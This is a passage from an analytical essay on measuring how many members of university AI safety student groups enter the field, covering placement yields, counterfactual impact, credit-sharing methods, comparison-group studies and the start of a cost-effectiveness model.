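Oxford's AI safety group began in January 2022. By that summer, according to *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* (2022), 65 people had signed up for its course, and its nine speaker events had each drawn between 24 and 73 people. At least two people in that summer's MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, had never come across AI safety or effective altruism before attending the group's events that spring.

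This result covers only two people, but it is more informative than a list of employers because it shows that the ideas were new to these students, so they weren't already on their way into the field. A bootcamp is only a step towards a career, so the result doesn't show that they stayed. The organisers later changed their aims and made their detailed account private.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) says its alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute. In *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* (2025), an advertisement for a six-week course, CAISH also invited working professionals and offered to consider covering travel costs for people in London. As at MIT, the group's alumni are therefore not necessarily graduates of the university.

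Stanford AI Alignment aims to accelerate students into AI safety careers, and *The Tree of Life* described how a group there might do it. Organisers would reach a wide range of students, quickly test who suited the work, and direct the most promising towards a core group and then towards jobs. There is no public count of how many people completed that path. Chin and Rodskog name Berkeley's club, along with Harvard's and MIT's, among the field's best sources of talent, but it doesn't appear to have published placement figures either.

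### Georgia Tech's two annual reports

The most detailed record comes from Georgia Tech, which admits a minority of its applicants but ranks well below the funder's top 15. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by the organisers Yixiong and Parv, reports that more than 160 people applied for the club's introductory course in 2024–25. The club ran 16 discussion groups of six to eight students, or 96 to 128 in all. The organisers estimated that fewer than 20 per cent of participants became engaged members, but that more than 90 per cent of engaged members and organisers had taken the course. They gave no figures for jobs or fellowships.

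A year later, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reported that 15 or more members had obtained AI safety roles, which it defined as paid fellowships and full-time positions. Its list of "external opportunities" includes METR, Meta's alignment team, fellowships at MATS and Anthropic, the Georgia House of Representatives, the American Enterprise Institute (a think tank) and many SPAR projects.

A permanent job at METR is a career change in the strict sense, while ten weeks at MATS may lead to one, and SPAR is part-time. The organisers don't say how many of the 15 fall into each category, or whether they counted SPAR projects.

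They do describe two of the people. Parv met Yixiong at a dinner, became an organiser within about a week, and then won a place on Astra, an AI safety fellowship. Parv is now METR's chief of staff. Glenn Matlin was a doctoral student in computer science who talked to both of them at length about his research. He is now on an extension of the MATS fellowship and is starting an organisation. In an April 2026 Georgia Tech news story, he credited the club's course with helping him apply to MATS.

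Both accounts suggest the club made a difference, but neither is about an ordinary undergraduate who took a reading course and then found a job. Parv helped run the club. Matlin was already training as a researcher, and he recruited many undergraduates from the club for his own projects.

### One yield, five answers

The club's figures allow a rough calculation of yield, meaning placements divided by participants. In the autumn of 2025 it accepted 80 of 244 applicants to its technical and policy courses, and in the spring it accepted 89 of 115. With 15 placements, the yield per person accepted is

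15 ÷ (80 + 89) = 15 ÷ 169 = 0.089,

or about 9 per cent. Other denominators are just as easy to defend.

| Denominator | People | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in 2025–26 | 359 | 4% |
| Course participants in 2024–25 and 2025–26 together | 265 to 297 | 5 to 6% |
| People accepted in 2025–26 | 169 | 9% |
| People still attending at the end of a 2025–26 course | About 100 | 15% |
| Active members | 50 to 100 | 15 to 30% |

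The club roughly estimates that its technical discussion groups ended at half their starting size and its policy groups at 85 per cent. If all 126 people accepted to the technical groups and all 43 accepted to the policy groups turned up at the start, about 100 remained at the end.

A club that wanted to impress a funder could therefore report the 15 people who found AI safety roles in a year as up to 30 per cent of its active members, while a critic could report them as 4 per cent of its applicants.

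Changing the numerator affects the yield just as much. The club doesn't publish how many of the 15 had full-time jobs and how many had fellowships. If five had jobs and only those counted as career changes, the yield per person accepted would be 3 per cent instead of 9.

None of the five rows follows the same people from the start of a course to a job. Parv was already a leading organiser in 2024–25 and so belongs to an earlier intake, while some of the 169 participants may find work in 2027 or later. Dividing one year's placements by the same year's intake understates the share of participants a growing club places, because its placements come from earlier, smaller intakes. Dividing the 15 placements by the previous year's 96 to 128 participants gives 12 to 16 per cent. To measure the share properly, the club would have to find out where everyone who started in, say, autumn 2025 was three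 years later.

The denominator also includes people whom a student club would not be expected to place. Of the 169 people accepted, 27 were not students, and 75 took the course online.

### Will fewer than 1 per cent find jobs?

When AI safety clubs were first spreading, one critic argued that it would be hard to sustain a community around a cause in which fewer than 1 per cent of members could get jobs. The critic thought much of the organisers' effort would be wasted and that they would do better to recruit directly for AI safety posts. The critic pointed out that recent hiring rounds for technical researchers at Anthropic and Redwood had attracted about 100 applicants per place, most of them underqualified.

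But an employer's acceptance rate can be much lower than the share of club members who find work, because one person may apply to many employers. If the same 100 people apply to ten employers and each employer hires a different one of them, every employer rejects 99 per cent of applicants, yet 10 per cent of the applicants get jobs. Another participant in the discussion also attributed the low acceptance rates to vague job advertisements, which listed few firm requirements and so drew many hopeful applications.

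Georgia Tech's placement rate is well above 1 per cent with every denominator in the table, but this comparison slightly favours the club because the critic was talking about jobs and most of the club's named destinations are fellowships. The club would need two full-time jobs to exceed 1 per cent of the 169 people accepted, and four to exceed 1 per cent of all 359 applicants. Judging by the named destinations, two is very likely and four is plausible. The field was also much smaller when the critic wrote.

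The prediction of under 1 per cent therefore looks too pessimistic for Georgia Tech in a good year. The complaint about wasted effort is harder to dismiss, and the club's organisers partly agree with it. They now advise other groups to focus on a few highly motivated members rather than reach as many people as possible.

The club also gained few lasting members from its "upskilling" groups, in which students worked through a demanding programming curriculum together. In spring 2025, when the first eight people had joined, Yixiong and Parv reported that a majority planned to become full-time AI safety researchers. A year later, only two of about 40 participants still worked with the club. The organisers closed the programme, concluding that such a demanding curriculum needs closer contact with participants. Some of the others may have continued elsewhere, but the drop is a reason not to count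 students' career plans as career outcomes.

Still, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative calls its introductory courses its most impactful offering, because it finds the few members it later invests in there. The organisers recommend running more such courses when there are enough promising applicants, since they can't reliably pick the best ones in advance and think they turned away several great ones in the autumn. On this view, a club teaches 169 people to find 15, and the time spent on the other 154 is part of the search. Whether that time is well spent depends on how many of the 15 the club could have found with less work, for instance by asking lecturers for names.

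### Kairos's 80 people

Kairos, which funds and mentors many of the clubs, carried out a wider search in 2026. It collected the records of all its past programmes, had an AI agent look for participants who now worked full-time in AI safety, and checked each match by hand. Staff found about 80 people, counting only those at organisations they considered committed to AI safety or policy, which they describe as a relatively high bar.

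This definition is stricter than Georgia Tech's because it excludes fellowships. Kairos also describes its checking, calling the review "shallow" and the result conservative. Checking by hand removes the agent's wrong matches, but it can't add people the agent failed to find, such as someone with a common name and no public profile. The count of 80 former participants now in such jobs is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

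Kairos's count of 80 isn't a count of people from university groups, so it could include many people who never belonged to one and leave out many who did. Kairos's programmes include SPAR, the Global Challenges Project workshops and a residency for people who want to do non-research work, and none of these requires membership of a group. Its programme for university groups, the Pathfinder Fellowship, supports organisers rather than ordinary members, and had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025. A student who took a group's reading course and then found a job without joining SPAR or a workshop might never appear in Kairos's records.

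Kairos doesn't say how many people have taken part in its programmes in total, so the yield can't be calculated. Dividing 80 by the 374 people in the autumn 2025 rounds of SPAR and Pathfinder gives 21 per cent, which is far too high because the 80 come from every round. The yield would be 8 per cent with 1,000 total participants and 4 per cent with 2,000.

Adding the 80 to other organisations' totals could count some people twice. For example, BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 123 graduates working on AI safety, some of whom may also have gone through a club or SPAR.

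### How quickly participants start to contribute

When Kairos started in 2024, it estimated that the most promising people in its programmes would take one to three years to begin having an impact. It now estimates about five to nine months. It thinks the main reason is a greater sense of urgency, which has led more people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to work on AI risk.

The new estimate applies only to a select group, which Kairos finds hard to define precisely but suggests might be the top 10 per cent of SPAR participants and the top 30 per cent of Pathfinder fellows. Pathfinder fellows organise clubs, so the estimate doesn't cover the typical member of a reading group.

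The time will also seem too short if Kairos looked mainly at people who had already found work. If four of ten promising participants start useful work after seven months and the other six after 30, the average is almost 21 months. But a check after one year would find only the first four, whose average is seven months. Kairos cites several lines of evidence for its estimate but doesn't give the calculation, so it is unclear how much this affects the result. It could avoid the problem by comparing the share of each intake that started useful work within nine months.

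An organiser at the University of Chicago gave a much slower estimate in 2025, in reply to Yixiong and Parv. The organiser thought a first research project with the club could save a beginner about a year, but that getting from first year to a good research organisation would still take three years or more. Three Chicago students had left university because they expected AI to advance too quickly for them to wait. The two estimates may be compatible, since Kairos describes the fastest participants and the organiser describes beginners.

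The difference matters when deciding whether to fund student groups. Kairos had considered moving away from early-career people because they might not be ready in time, but the new estimate persuaded it to expand its work with university groups. If most members take three years, that decision depends heavily on the minority who take less than one.

### People missing from the lists

The clubs' lists of destinations include only successes. A club hears when a member joins Anthropic, but may not hear from one who gave up on AI safety or left after an unpleasant experience. Kairos started from its full programme records, but published only the number of people it found in full-time jobs.

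Alumni who go on to make AI more powerful are a particular problem because they can be mistaken for successes. MIT AI Alignment says that alumni have joined OpenAI but not which teams they joined, whereas Georgia Tech's club specifies Meta's alignment team. In the discussion of *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, one commenter said they knew of people who had come through AI safety community-building, couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs, and went to work on AI capabilities. Another guessed that university AI safety programmes produced about one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers, and thought one for every 10 to 50 was plausible, but had little confidence in these numbers. A third thought the proportion of capabilities researchers was higher and wished someone had data.

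The timing of reports adds another bias. Georgia Tech's organisers call 2025–26 an "outlier year", and clubs with nothing to celebrate have less reason to write a retrospective. Chance alone can produce an impressive year somewhere. If 50 clubs each averaged eight placements a year and the numbers varied at random around that average (following a Poisson distribution), each club would have about a 1.7 per cent chance of reaching 15 in a given year. The chance that at least one of the 50 did so would be

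1 − 0.983⁵⁰ ≈ 0.58.

A reader who saw only the Georgia Tech club's report would think the clubs were nearly twice as productive as they were. The club's result may be due more to good organising than to luck, but one year of data isn't enough to tell.

Many of the people counted were also interested before a club did much for them. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reports that almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship or seems likely to stay in the field had expressed interest in AI safety early on. It also found that more than 95 per cent of the new undergraduates who want to do research with it have already had some exposure to technical research. The club may be good at spotting such people and introducing them to employers, which is useful even if it did not create their interest.

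### Comparing selective and less selective universities

These figures can't show whether clubs at the most selective universities place more of their members. No club at Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Oxford or Cambridge has published a placement count, and the only figures to compare them with come from a single good year at Georgia Tech, which is also selective.

The clubs' counts of research papers aren't comparable. Georgia Tech credits its club's members with 13 papers at top conferences in two years, while Harvard's club reported more than 24 works in one summer. Harvard's total includes policy reports and preprints as well as conference papers, and some contributors were already experienced researchers when they joined the club. Sources also differ on course size. The Georgia Tech news story reports that more than 70 students take the course each semester, but the club's own figures for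 autumn 2025 show 80 people accepted, only 58 of them students.

Attendance is the closest thing to a like-for-like figure. About 46 per cent of those who enrolled in Harvard's and MIT's introductory course in 2022 were still attending late in the term, and Georgia Tech's technical groups kept about 50 per cent in 2025–26. So students at the two more selective universities were no more likely to finish a reading course than those at Georgia Tech, although the courses were three years apart and finishing a course is very different from finding a job.

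Georgia Tech's record shows that a club at a university outside the top 15 can have 15 or more placements in a year, so a funder that supported only the most famous universities would miss some of the people it was looking for. But the record can't establish whether spending the same money at MIT would have led to more placements.

Kairos may eventually have the data for a proper comparison. It is testing Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants, which it hopes organisations will use to track the results of their programmes. If clubs recorded everyone who started an introductory course, along with their university and the date, Kairos could compare intakes from dozens of campuses using the same definition of a job. But people can opt out at any time, and those who have lost interest in AI safety have the least reason to stay in.

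## What would have happened without the groups

Let *N* be the number of people in a group, *p*₁ the average chance that a member enters the field, and *p*₀ the average chance for the same people if the group had never existed. The number of people the group adds to the field is

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

If 20 of 100 members go into AI safety, and 15 would have done so without the group, then *p*₁ is 0.20, *p*₀ is 0.15 and the group has added 5 people. The group's alumni page could still list all 20, and each of them might truthfully say that the group had helped. The 5 is a net figure, so the group might have brought in 7 people and put off 2 who would otherwise have entered.

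The other 15 members may have started sooner because of the group. If it saved each of them a year, it added 15 years of work, which is small compared with the 200 years from five extra people with 40-year careers. The speed-up matters more if the next few years are decisive. Suppose that only work in the first six years after joining counts, that all 20 members start work after two years, and that the 15 would have started after three years without the group. The five extra people then contribute four years each, or 20 years, while the speed-up still adds 15, which is 43 per cent of the combined 35. BlueDot Impact says that it also mostly sped people up.

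A group can measure *p*₁ by keeping good records. Estimating *p*₀ is much harder, and most of the common mistakes make the group look more effective than it is.

### Members who were already interested

For a group's members, *p*₀ is probably well above the average for their university. Students who fill in an application, do some reading and attend an interview would have been more likely than most to find the field on their own. Strict entry requirements widen the gap. One organiser had lengthened an application form to deter people who might drop out, but decided to shorten it after a commenter pointed out that very keen recruits would probably have become involved anyway.

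That exchange took place in the discussion of Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside's *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, which tested whether organisers could predict who would become involved. Yale's effective altruism group interviewed applicants for its introductory course, scored them on several criteria and admitted roughly the top 15. The organisers began to doubt the scores when some people who had barely got in became extremely engaged. For each of four cohorts, they ranked participants by later engagement, from becoming president of the group down to dropping out for good. They then calculated the correlation between this ranking and the interview ranking, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

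| Cohort | People interviewed | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The intervals are so wide that the scores could have been quite good predictors or worse than useless. Commenters also objected that the test covered only people the group had admitted. One wrote that height hardly predicts pay among professional basketball players, but teams are still right to choose tall players. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most applicants in the spring cohorts, so the objection applied less to those cohorts. They stopped recommending that other groups be selective. An effective altruism group at the London School of Economics repeated the test and also found no simple correlation between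 total scores and engagement, though it blamed this on how it had added up the scores.

Professional selectors also have trouble predicting who will do well. MATS found that everything in its application forms explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them.

If organisers can't predict which applicants will stay involved, they probably can't tell from an interview who would have entered the field anyway. But when scores carry little information, applicants just above the cut-off resemble those just below it, so a researcher could fairly estimate the course's effect by comparing the two groups' later careers. Yale's organisers did not have data on rejected applicants' careers. They knew of about three who had later become involved with the group, all of whom had reapplied and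 taken the course. They thought rejected applicants rarely became involved partly because the course itself made people engaged and partly because rejection put people off. Most of their engagement scale also measured participation in Yale's own activities, which rejected applicants had less chance to join.

### Participants' and organisers' accounts

People can correctly report that they changed their plans after joining a programme but be wrong about why. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* shows how large this error can be. Impact Academy, a nonprofit, ran Future Academy, a free six-month programme for students and people early in their careers, and surveyed both participants and rejected applicants. Among participants, 92 per cent said they had changed their career strategy in ways they thought would increase their impact, as did 71 per cent of the rejected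 applicants who replied. Surveying only participants could have made the programme seem responsible for the whole 92 per cent, but the difference between the groups was only 21 percentage points, and the groups were so small that even this could be chance.

Organisers' estimates of their own programme's influence add another source of error, because organisers want the programme to have worked. Impact Academy's staff scored each participant's expected career contribution before and after the programme, then multiplied the change by their estimate of the programme's influence, which could be 0, 10, 50 or 100 per cent. Participants' combined score rose from 28 to 79, and staff credited the programme with 22.8 of those 51 points, or about 45 per cent. If they had chosen 10 per cent for everyone, the credit would have been about 5 points. Staff also asked participants about the programme's influence,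 and acknowledged that they themselves were "obviously biased".

### Jobs that someone else would have filled

Even a correct count of extra entrants can overstate the extra work done. If a group's alumnus takes a post that another good candidate would have filled, the employer gains only the difference between their work. There are often other candidates. Dahlgren's *The repugnant conclusion about effective altruism* gives MATS's acceptance rate as 4 to 7 per cent, which means MATS rejects at least 13 applicants for each one it accepts.

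When an alumnus takes a job that someone else would have filled, the group's impact depends on what that runner-up does instead. If the alumnus does 10 per cent more good in the job than the runner-up would have done, and the runner-up leaves the field, the group has added about a tenth of a career. If the runner-up takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, the group has added about a whole career. The runner-up might also displace a third person, who displaces a fourth, until someone leaves the field or fills a vacancy. Groups therefore add most when employers have money but can't find suitable people, and least when many good applicants compete for a fixed number of jobs. Alumni who found organisations create new jobs and so mostly avoid this problem, unless another founder would have used the same funding just as well.

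If replacements would have done 60 per cent of the work of the five extra people in the example, the group has added the equivalent of two careers rather than five.

### Dividing the credit between two programmes

Another problem is that several organisations may count the same career. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) compares this to the World Health Organization's statistics in the 1990s, when groups using different methods sometimes counted one death two or three times. The analogy is imperfect because a death should be counted only once, while two programmes can both be right to claim the same career, as with Ruth's club and MATS. The mistake is to add their claims together.

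A funder who evaluates each programme separately can spend more than the resulting careers are worth. Suppose a student needs both a club and a later fellowship to enter AI safety, a funder values the resulting career at $400,000, and each programme costs $250,000 for every such student. (These figures are invented.) Each programme looks worthwhile, because closing it alone would save $250,000 but lose $400,000 of value. But the two together cost $500,000, so the funder would do better to close both than to keep both. The right calculation depends on whether the funder is deciding about one programme or the whole sequence.

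*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends dividing credit by Shapley value, a method from game theory in which the shares always add up to the total. A participant's Shapley value is their average contribution over every order in which the participants could have arrived. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) illustrates this with two farmers moving a rock that is too heavy for either alone. The rock moves only once the second farmer arrives, so whoever comes second gets all the credit for that order, and averaging over the two orders gives each farmer half.

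For a group and a fellowship, let *v* be the years of work a person does with the programmes named in brackets. The group's Shapley value is

½ × [*v*(group) − *v*(neither)] + ½ × [*v*(both) − *v*(fellowship)].

The table applies this to a person who does 40 years of work with both programmes and none with neither.

| Situation | Years with group only | Years with fellowship only | Counterfactual impact: group, fellowship | Shapley value: group, fellowship |
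|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs both | 0 | 0 | 40, 40 | 20, 20 |
| Either is enough | 40 | 40 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |
| The fellowship sometimes works alone | 0 | 10 | 30, 40 | 15, 25 |

In the last row, the person has a one-in-four chance of entering the field through the fellowship alone, which is worth 10 years on average. The group's share is then the average of 0 and 30, or 15 years. The Shapley values in each row add up to the 40 years of work the person does, while the counterfactual impacts add up to 80, 0 and 70 years in the three rows.

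Shapley values can also divide credit between employers and applicants. In one of Sempere's examples, three equally qualified people with nothing else to do apply for one job. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero, because either of the others could have taken the job. The Shapley value is 75 per cent of the credit for the employer and about 8 per cent for each applicant.

Sempere argues that organisations should maximise their Shapley value because pursuing counterfactual impact can lead them to crowd into the same projects. For example, two donors with $1,000 each could jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or separately fund two projects worth 10 units each. Each donor's counterfactual impact would be 15 units from the joint project but only 10 from a separate one. If both maximise counterfactual impact, they will fund the joint project and produce 15 units of good instead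 of 20.

One objection to using the Shapley value is that a funder usually needs to estimate what would happen if a group closed, and dividing up past credit doesn't improve that estimate. When either programme alone would have been enough, closing the student group loses nothing, although its Shapley value is 20 years.

Côté and Steuwer argue that the method is impractical in aid work because it needs far more information than evaluators ever have. The same is true of careers. With two influences, an evaluator must estimate how the person's life would have gone in four situations, and with five influences, in 32. Credit also depends on who counts as a separate participant. If the person needed a club, a mentor, a fellowship and an employer, each gets a quarter of the credit, but treating the mentor as part of the fellowship raises the club's share to a third.

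One participant in the discussion of *Forget replaceability for community projects* suggested a rougher test, which is to ask what fraction of the credit project founders would give their local effective altruism group, as a company gives shares to early backers. The participant thought the fraction would probably be small, though advocates of movement-building often seemed to assume that the group deserved a majority. This test avoids guessing what careers people would have had without the group, but it measures how much credit people would willingly give, which is closer to attributed than to counterfactual impact.

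### Studies with a comparison group

No published study appears to have randomly assigned students to an effective altruism or AI safety group, or compared members with students on a waiting list. The closest evidence comes from three evaluations of related programmes.

| Programme | Offered a place | Comparison group | Main result | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one career advice | 68 | 66 applicants, chosen at random | More career-related action | Many, especially in the comparison group |
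| Online course | 161 | 160 applicants, chosen at random | More changes in career plans | Many, especially in the comparison group |
| Future Academy | 25 | 30 rejected applicants, not random | Higher ratings of expected career contribution | 16 of the 30 |

Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people get into work that benefits animals, ran the two randomised studies on people who applied for its services in 2020. One study tested a career advice call of about an hour, and the other tested an online course of about nine weeks on effective altruism, animal advocacy and career planning. Half the applicants to each service were offered a place, and the other half got an apologetic email saying no place was available. The organisation registered both designs in advance and surveyed people six months after they applied.

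The calls raised the average score for career-related actions by 1.05 points on the organisation's own scale. For example, the share of people who reported finding a new role that could help them have an impact for animals was about ten percentage points higher than in the comparison group. People offered a call also rated their expected impact 0.48 points higher, roughly as if a quarter of them had moved up one step on the scale. The course raised the score for career plans by 0.67 points, and the share of people who reported a substantial change in their long-term plans was about ten percentage points higher. Neither service had a clear effect on attitudes.

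Animal Advocacy Careers called these results tentative evidence of positive effects. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The two studies also tested four outcomes each. If the eight tests were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 34 per cent (1 − 0.95⁸).

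Missing answers are a more serious problem than the small samples. David Reinstein, who had given feedback on the studies, pointed out that more people had dropped out of the comparison groups than out of the groups offered a service. This difference can make a service appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a course has no effect, and 30 of the 100 people in each group change their plans. In the group offered the course, 27 of those 30 answer the survey, as do 33 of the other 70, so 45 per cent of the answers report a change. In the comparison group, 15 of the 30 and 30 of the other 70 answer, so only 33 per cent of the answers report a change, and the course appears to have changed the plans of 12 people in every 100.

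Reinstein didn't think anyone could be confident that either service had worked. He was more hopeful about a second check, in which Animal Advocacy Careers used LinkedIn profiles to compare people's jobs when they applied with their jobs 7.5 to 13 months later. People who ignore a survey may still have a profile, and they have less reason to flatter the organisation on it. The organisation also found these results promising, but thought the period was too short for most people to have acted on their plans.

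Both services are similar to what student groups offer. Animal Advocacy Careers compared its course to groups' introductory fellowships and suggested that most groups might do better to concentrate on one-to-one calls, which cost little to set up. But only 42 of the 161 people offered the course finished all of it, and they studied online, without the friends, dinners and retreats that group members often mention. The applicants had also sought help with careers helping animals. A student who happens to attend an AI safety talk may be easier to influence because they have no career plans yet, or harder to influence because they aren't looking for any.

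Animal Advocacy Careers stopped randomising after the first round. Its annual review says it would not withhold the service from a control group again, and its report on the studies notes that the design had kept participant numbers down. In its later evaluations, Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) interviewed people who had found relevant jobs after taking the course. It credited the course with the equivalent of five strong candidates appearing "out of nowhere" and taking an average job at an effective animal charity. This measure covers actual jobs, which the trials mostly did not, but it again relies on successful participants' opinions of what would have happened without the course.

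### What Future Academy found

Future Academy was more like a student group. Of its participants, 72 per cent were students, and 88 per cent had spent less than 100 hours on effective altruism and had never been to a meet-up. Between October 2022 and April 2023, they attended four in-person weekends, worked on a project with a mentor and received professional coaching. For comparison, Impact Academy contacted its 30 best rejected applicants, leaving out people who were already highly engaged, and 14 replied after being offered a $20 gift card.

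Ten of the 14 had done nothing similar in the meantime. The other four had joined a comparable fellowship, taken a local career course, taken part in a programme for university groups, or volunteered with their national effective altruism community. This is rare direct evidence of what people do when they can't join a programme. If students behaved the same way, about 30 per cent of those without a group would find a substitute, though 14 people are too few for a reliable figure.

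Impact Academy reported that the comparison group's total score for expected career contribution was about 40 per cent lower than the participants'. This overstates the gap because the participants' published scores cover 25 people, apparently including the four who dropped out, while staff scaled the comparison group up to only 21. Participants averaged 3.2 per person (79 ÷ 25) and the comparison group averaged 2.2 (46.5 ÷ 21), a gap of 30 per cent.

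Even the corrected gap depends heavily on a few people. Two of the 14 rejected applicants scored 10, the highest score anyone received. If one more had scored 10 instead of 1, the gap would have shrunk to about 10 per cent. Staff also rated the two groups differently. They knew the participants well, but for the rejected applicants they searched survey answers for relevant plans, looked up four people on LinkedIn and assumed that the other ten scored 0 or 1. This probably made the rejected applicants look worse, and so did staff having preferred the participants from the start. The missing 16 could have made the rejected applicants look better, since people who had lost interest were less likely to reply.

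The difference in professional contacts was much larger. Participants reported gaining an average of 14.2 people they could ask for guidance or a favour, compared with 3.2 for rejected applicants. New contacts are unsurprising after four weekends together, and groups that run retreats probably have a similar effect. It would take longer to find out whether the contacts lead to jobs.

### Trials that measured jobs, and a possible trial for groups

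Researchers outside the movement have run larger trials of careers programmes. In *LinkedIn(to) Job Opportunities*, Wheeler, Garlick and colleagues (2021) randomised whether people in job-readiness programmes learned to use LinkedIn. The training raised employment at the end of the programme by 7 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least a year. A modest intervention can therefore raise employment enough for a trial to detect, although helping people find any job is easier than helping them into one small field. Lighter interventions can have almost no effect. The Social Mobility Commission (2023) tested online careers prompts for young people in Britain and found only one significant effect, which was that the treatment group on one platform made 11.68 shortlists of options, against 11.34 in the control group. Only 32 per cent on that platform took up a motivational activity in the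 trial.

A trial of student groups would need about 900 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 15 to 20 per cent in the share who enter the field, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. No single club has that many applicants, but 50 clubs could provide the total of 1,800 if each randomised 36 people.

Turning people away for research has a drawback, which is presumably why Animal Advocacy Careers stopped doing it. But popular clubs such as Georgia Tech's already turn people away, so they would lose little by choosing among borderline applicants by lottery. A commenter on the Yale test similarly proposed random admission across the whole range of interview scores.

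The Yale group came close to creating a waiting list when it planned to guarantee a place in a later cohort to applicants it couldn't fit in. But it meant to give priority by year of study instead of drawing lots, and it had room for everyone it interviewed. A waiting list would measure only the effect of joining a term earlier, since everyone eventually gets a place. It could show whether a reading course changes plans within a few months, but a lottery with no later place for those who lose would be better for measuring the effect on careers. Rejected applicants might still learn from friends in the group, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

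Such a trial would also need a long follow-up period. Impact Academy cites an 80,000 Hours finding that its most valuable career changes took a median of two years to appear, and usually did not appear within the first year. The six-month surveys would have missed most changes of that kind, so their weak results are not strong evidence that such programmes fail.

### People put off, and careers that do harm

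Three Future Academy participants had difficult experiences with one organiser, whom they found too pushy about effective altruism, and became less inclined to engage with the movement. This did not appear in the answers to the survey question on negative effects, where only one of 21 respondents reported any, citing stress and travel time. Even the three complaints came from people who had stayed in touch with the organisers and wanted to help them improve.

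Impact Academy consulted about ten people and kept the organiser on with a development plan. Student groups have less supervision, and their organisers are often about 20 years old. A member who drifts away without strong feelings is almost no loss to the group, but one who would have entered the field and now avoids it counts as −1 in the formula. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

A group can also prepare people for jobs they don't get. Dahlgren argues that researchers without good mentors, computing power and collaborators mostly produce mediocre work, and that the organisations able to provide these hire only exceptional candidates. On that view, a club that persuades 20 students to try for AI safety when employers want only five leaves the other 15 worse off. A computer science student may lose little, because machine learning skills are valuable elsewhere.

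Some people worry that former members will use those same skills to make AI more powerful. People in the field have described graduates applying for both safety and capabilities jobs at the same time, and MATS participants joking that they would have to work on capabilities if they couldn't get safety jobs. One commenter concluded that creating more safety organisations and useful research directions matters more than persuading individual students. Another thought that groups now do less of this harm, since AI risk gets so much mainstream attention that a club adds little to the excitement about AI. A third warned that people who start out committed to safety may later move to capabilities work, so early figures could look too favourable.

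An earlier guess from the same discussion, one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers, doesn't show whether a group does more good than harm, because it includes people whose careers the group didn't change. Suppose 20 of a group's members go into safety and one goes into capabilities. If the group caused only five of the moves into safety but also caused the move into capabilities, the ratio of careers it changed is 5 to 1. The group then does net harm if a capabilities researcher does more than five times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. But the capabilities researcher might have chosen that career anyway, and so might some of the five who went into safety. If that researcher and two of the five would have, the group has reduced the number of capabilities researchers by two. This could well happen, since many of the strongest computer science students at selective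 universities have offers from AI companies with or without a safety club.

### Do groups really change career plans?

Around the time CEA was discontinuing its programme for full-time campus organisers, four community builders published a critique of the case for it. They argued that the movement might be overestimating and oversimplifying how far university groups can change career plans. They were mainly concerned that groups confuse highly engaged members with people who will have a large impact. An organiser can identify highly engaged members by noticing who shares the group's values, reads the material and keeps coming to events. Getting someone into an important job depends much more on skill, and employers differ in which skills they lack.

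The critics imagined a student called Charlotte, who completes an introductory fellowship, attends events and starts a research project on alternative proteins. She says the group helped her a lot. After graduating, she plans to travel and work for a year, then join an ordinary graduate scheme to gain experience. Her group would count her as a success, but it might take a decade to learn whether the group had changed her career. The critics added that a group's effect could be negative if it displaced other people or organisations that would have done a better job.

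Most participants do not stay engaged for long, even if they finish a course. *Why student groups should run summer fellowships* reports that 17 people completed Yale's spring 2021 fellowship and only four stayed involved with the group. Yale's organisers defended engagement as a measure, saying that many of their most engaged members had gone on to high-impact careers and credited the group. This shows a link between engagement and high-impact careers, but students who were already heading for such careers would also have had good reason to become engaged.

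The critics' claim that groups are unlikely to help the keen members they find into high-impact careers is weaker. A group that doesn't know exactly which skills an employer lacks can still introduce members to someone who does, and several people in the published career histories describe such introductions as decisive. AI safety clubs also often select for both technical ability and commitment, as Harvard's and MIT's did by recruiting in advanced classes. The animal advocacy trials, though flawed, found more evidence of an effect on plans and actions than on attitudes, as one would expect if programmes mainly help people act on values they already hold.

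The four didn't want groups to close. They accepted that respondents to the 2020 surveys had said university groups played a significant role, and thought community-building could be worth paying for even if its true value was a fraction of the published estimates. They asked funders to explain those estimates and suggested a clearer scale for future surveys. On that scale, "helped me a lot" might mean that a group had found the person a new job, and "slightly helped me" that it had introduced them to a potential employer. This would make answers easier to compare, although respondents would still have to guess whether they would have found another job anyway.

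## A cost-effectiveness model of a student group at a top university

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (July 2023) is the most detailed published attempt to compare a student group's benefits with its cost. It estimated that a group costing $350,000 would produce 50 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), or about 140 per $1 million. The Center commissioned the model to help it choose between ways of bringing people into the field. The group is a hypothetical blend of the AI safety clubs at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, and the modellers describe it as high-cost and high-engagement. Harvard's club was only about a year old at the time, so it was too early to observe how its members' careers turned out.

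### The unit

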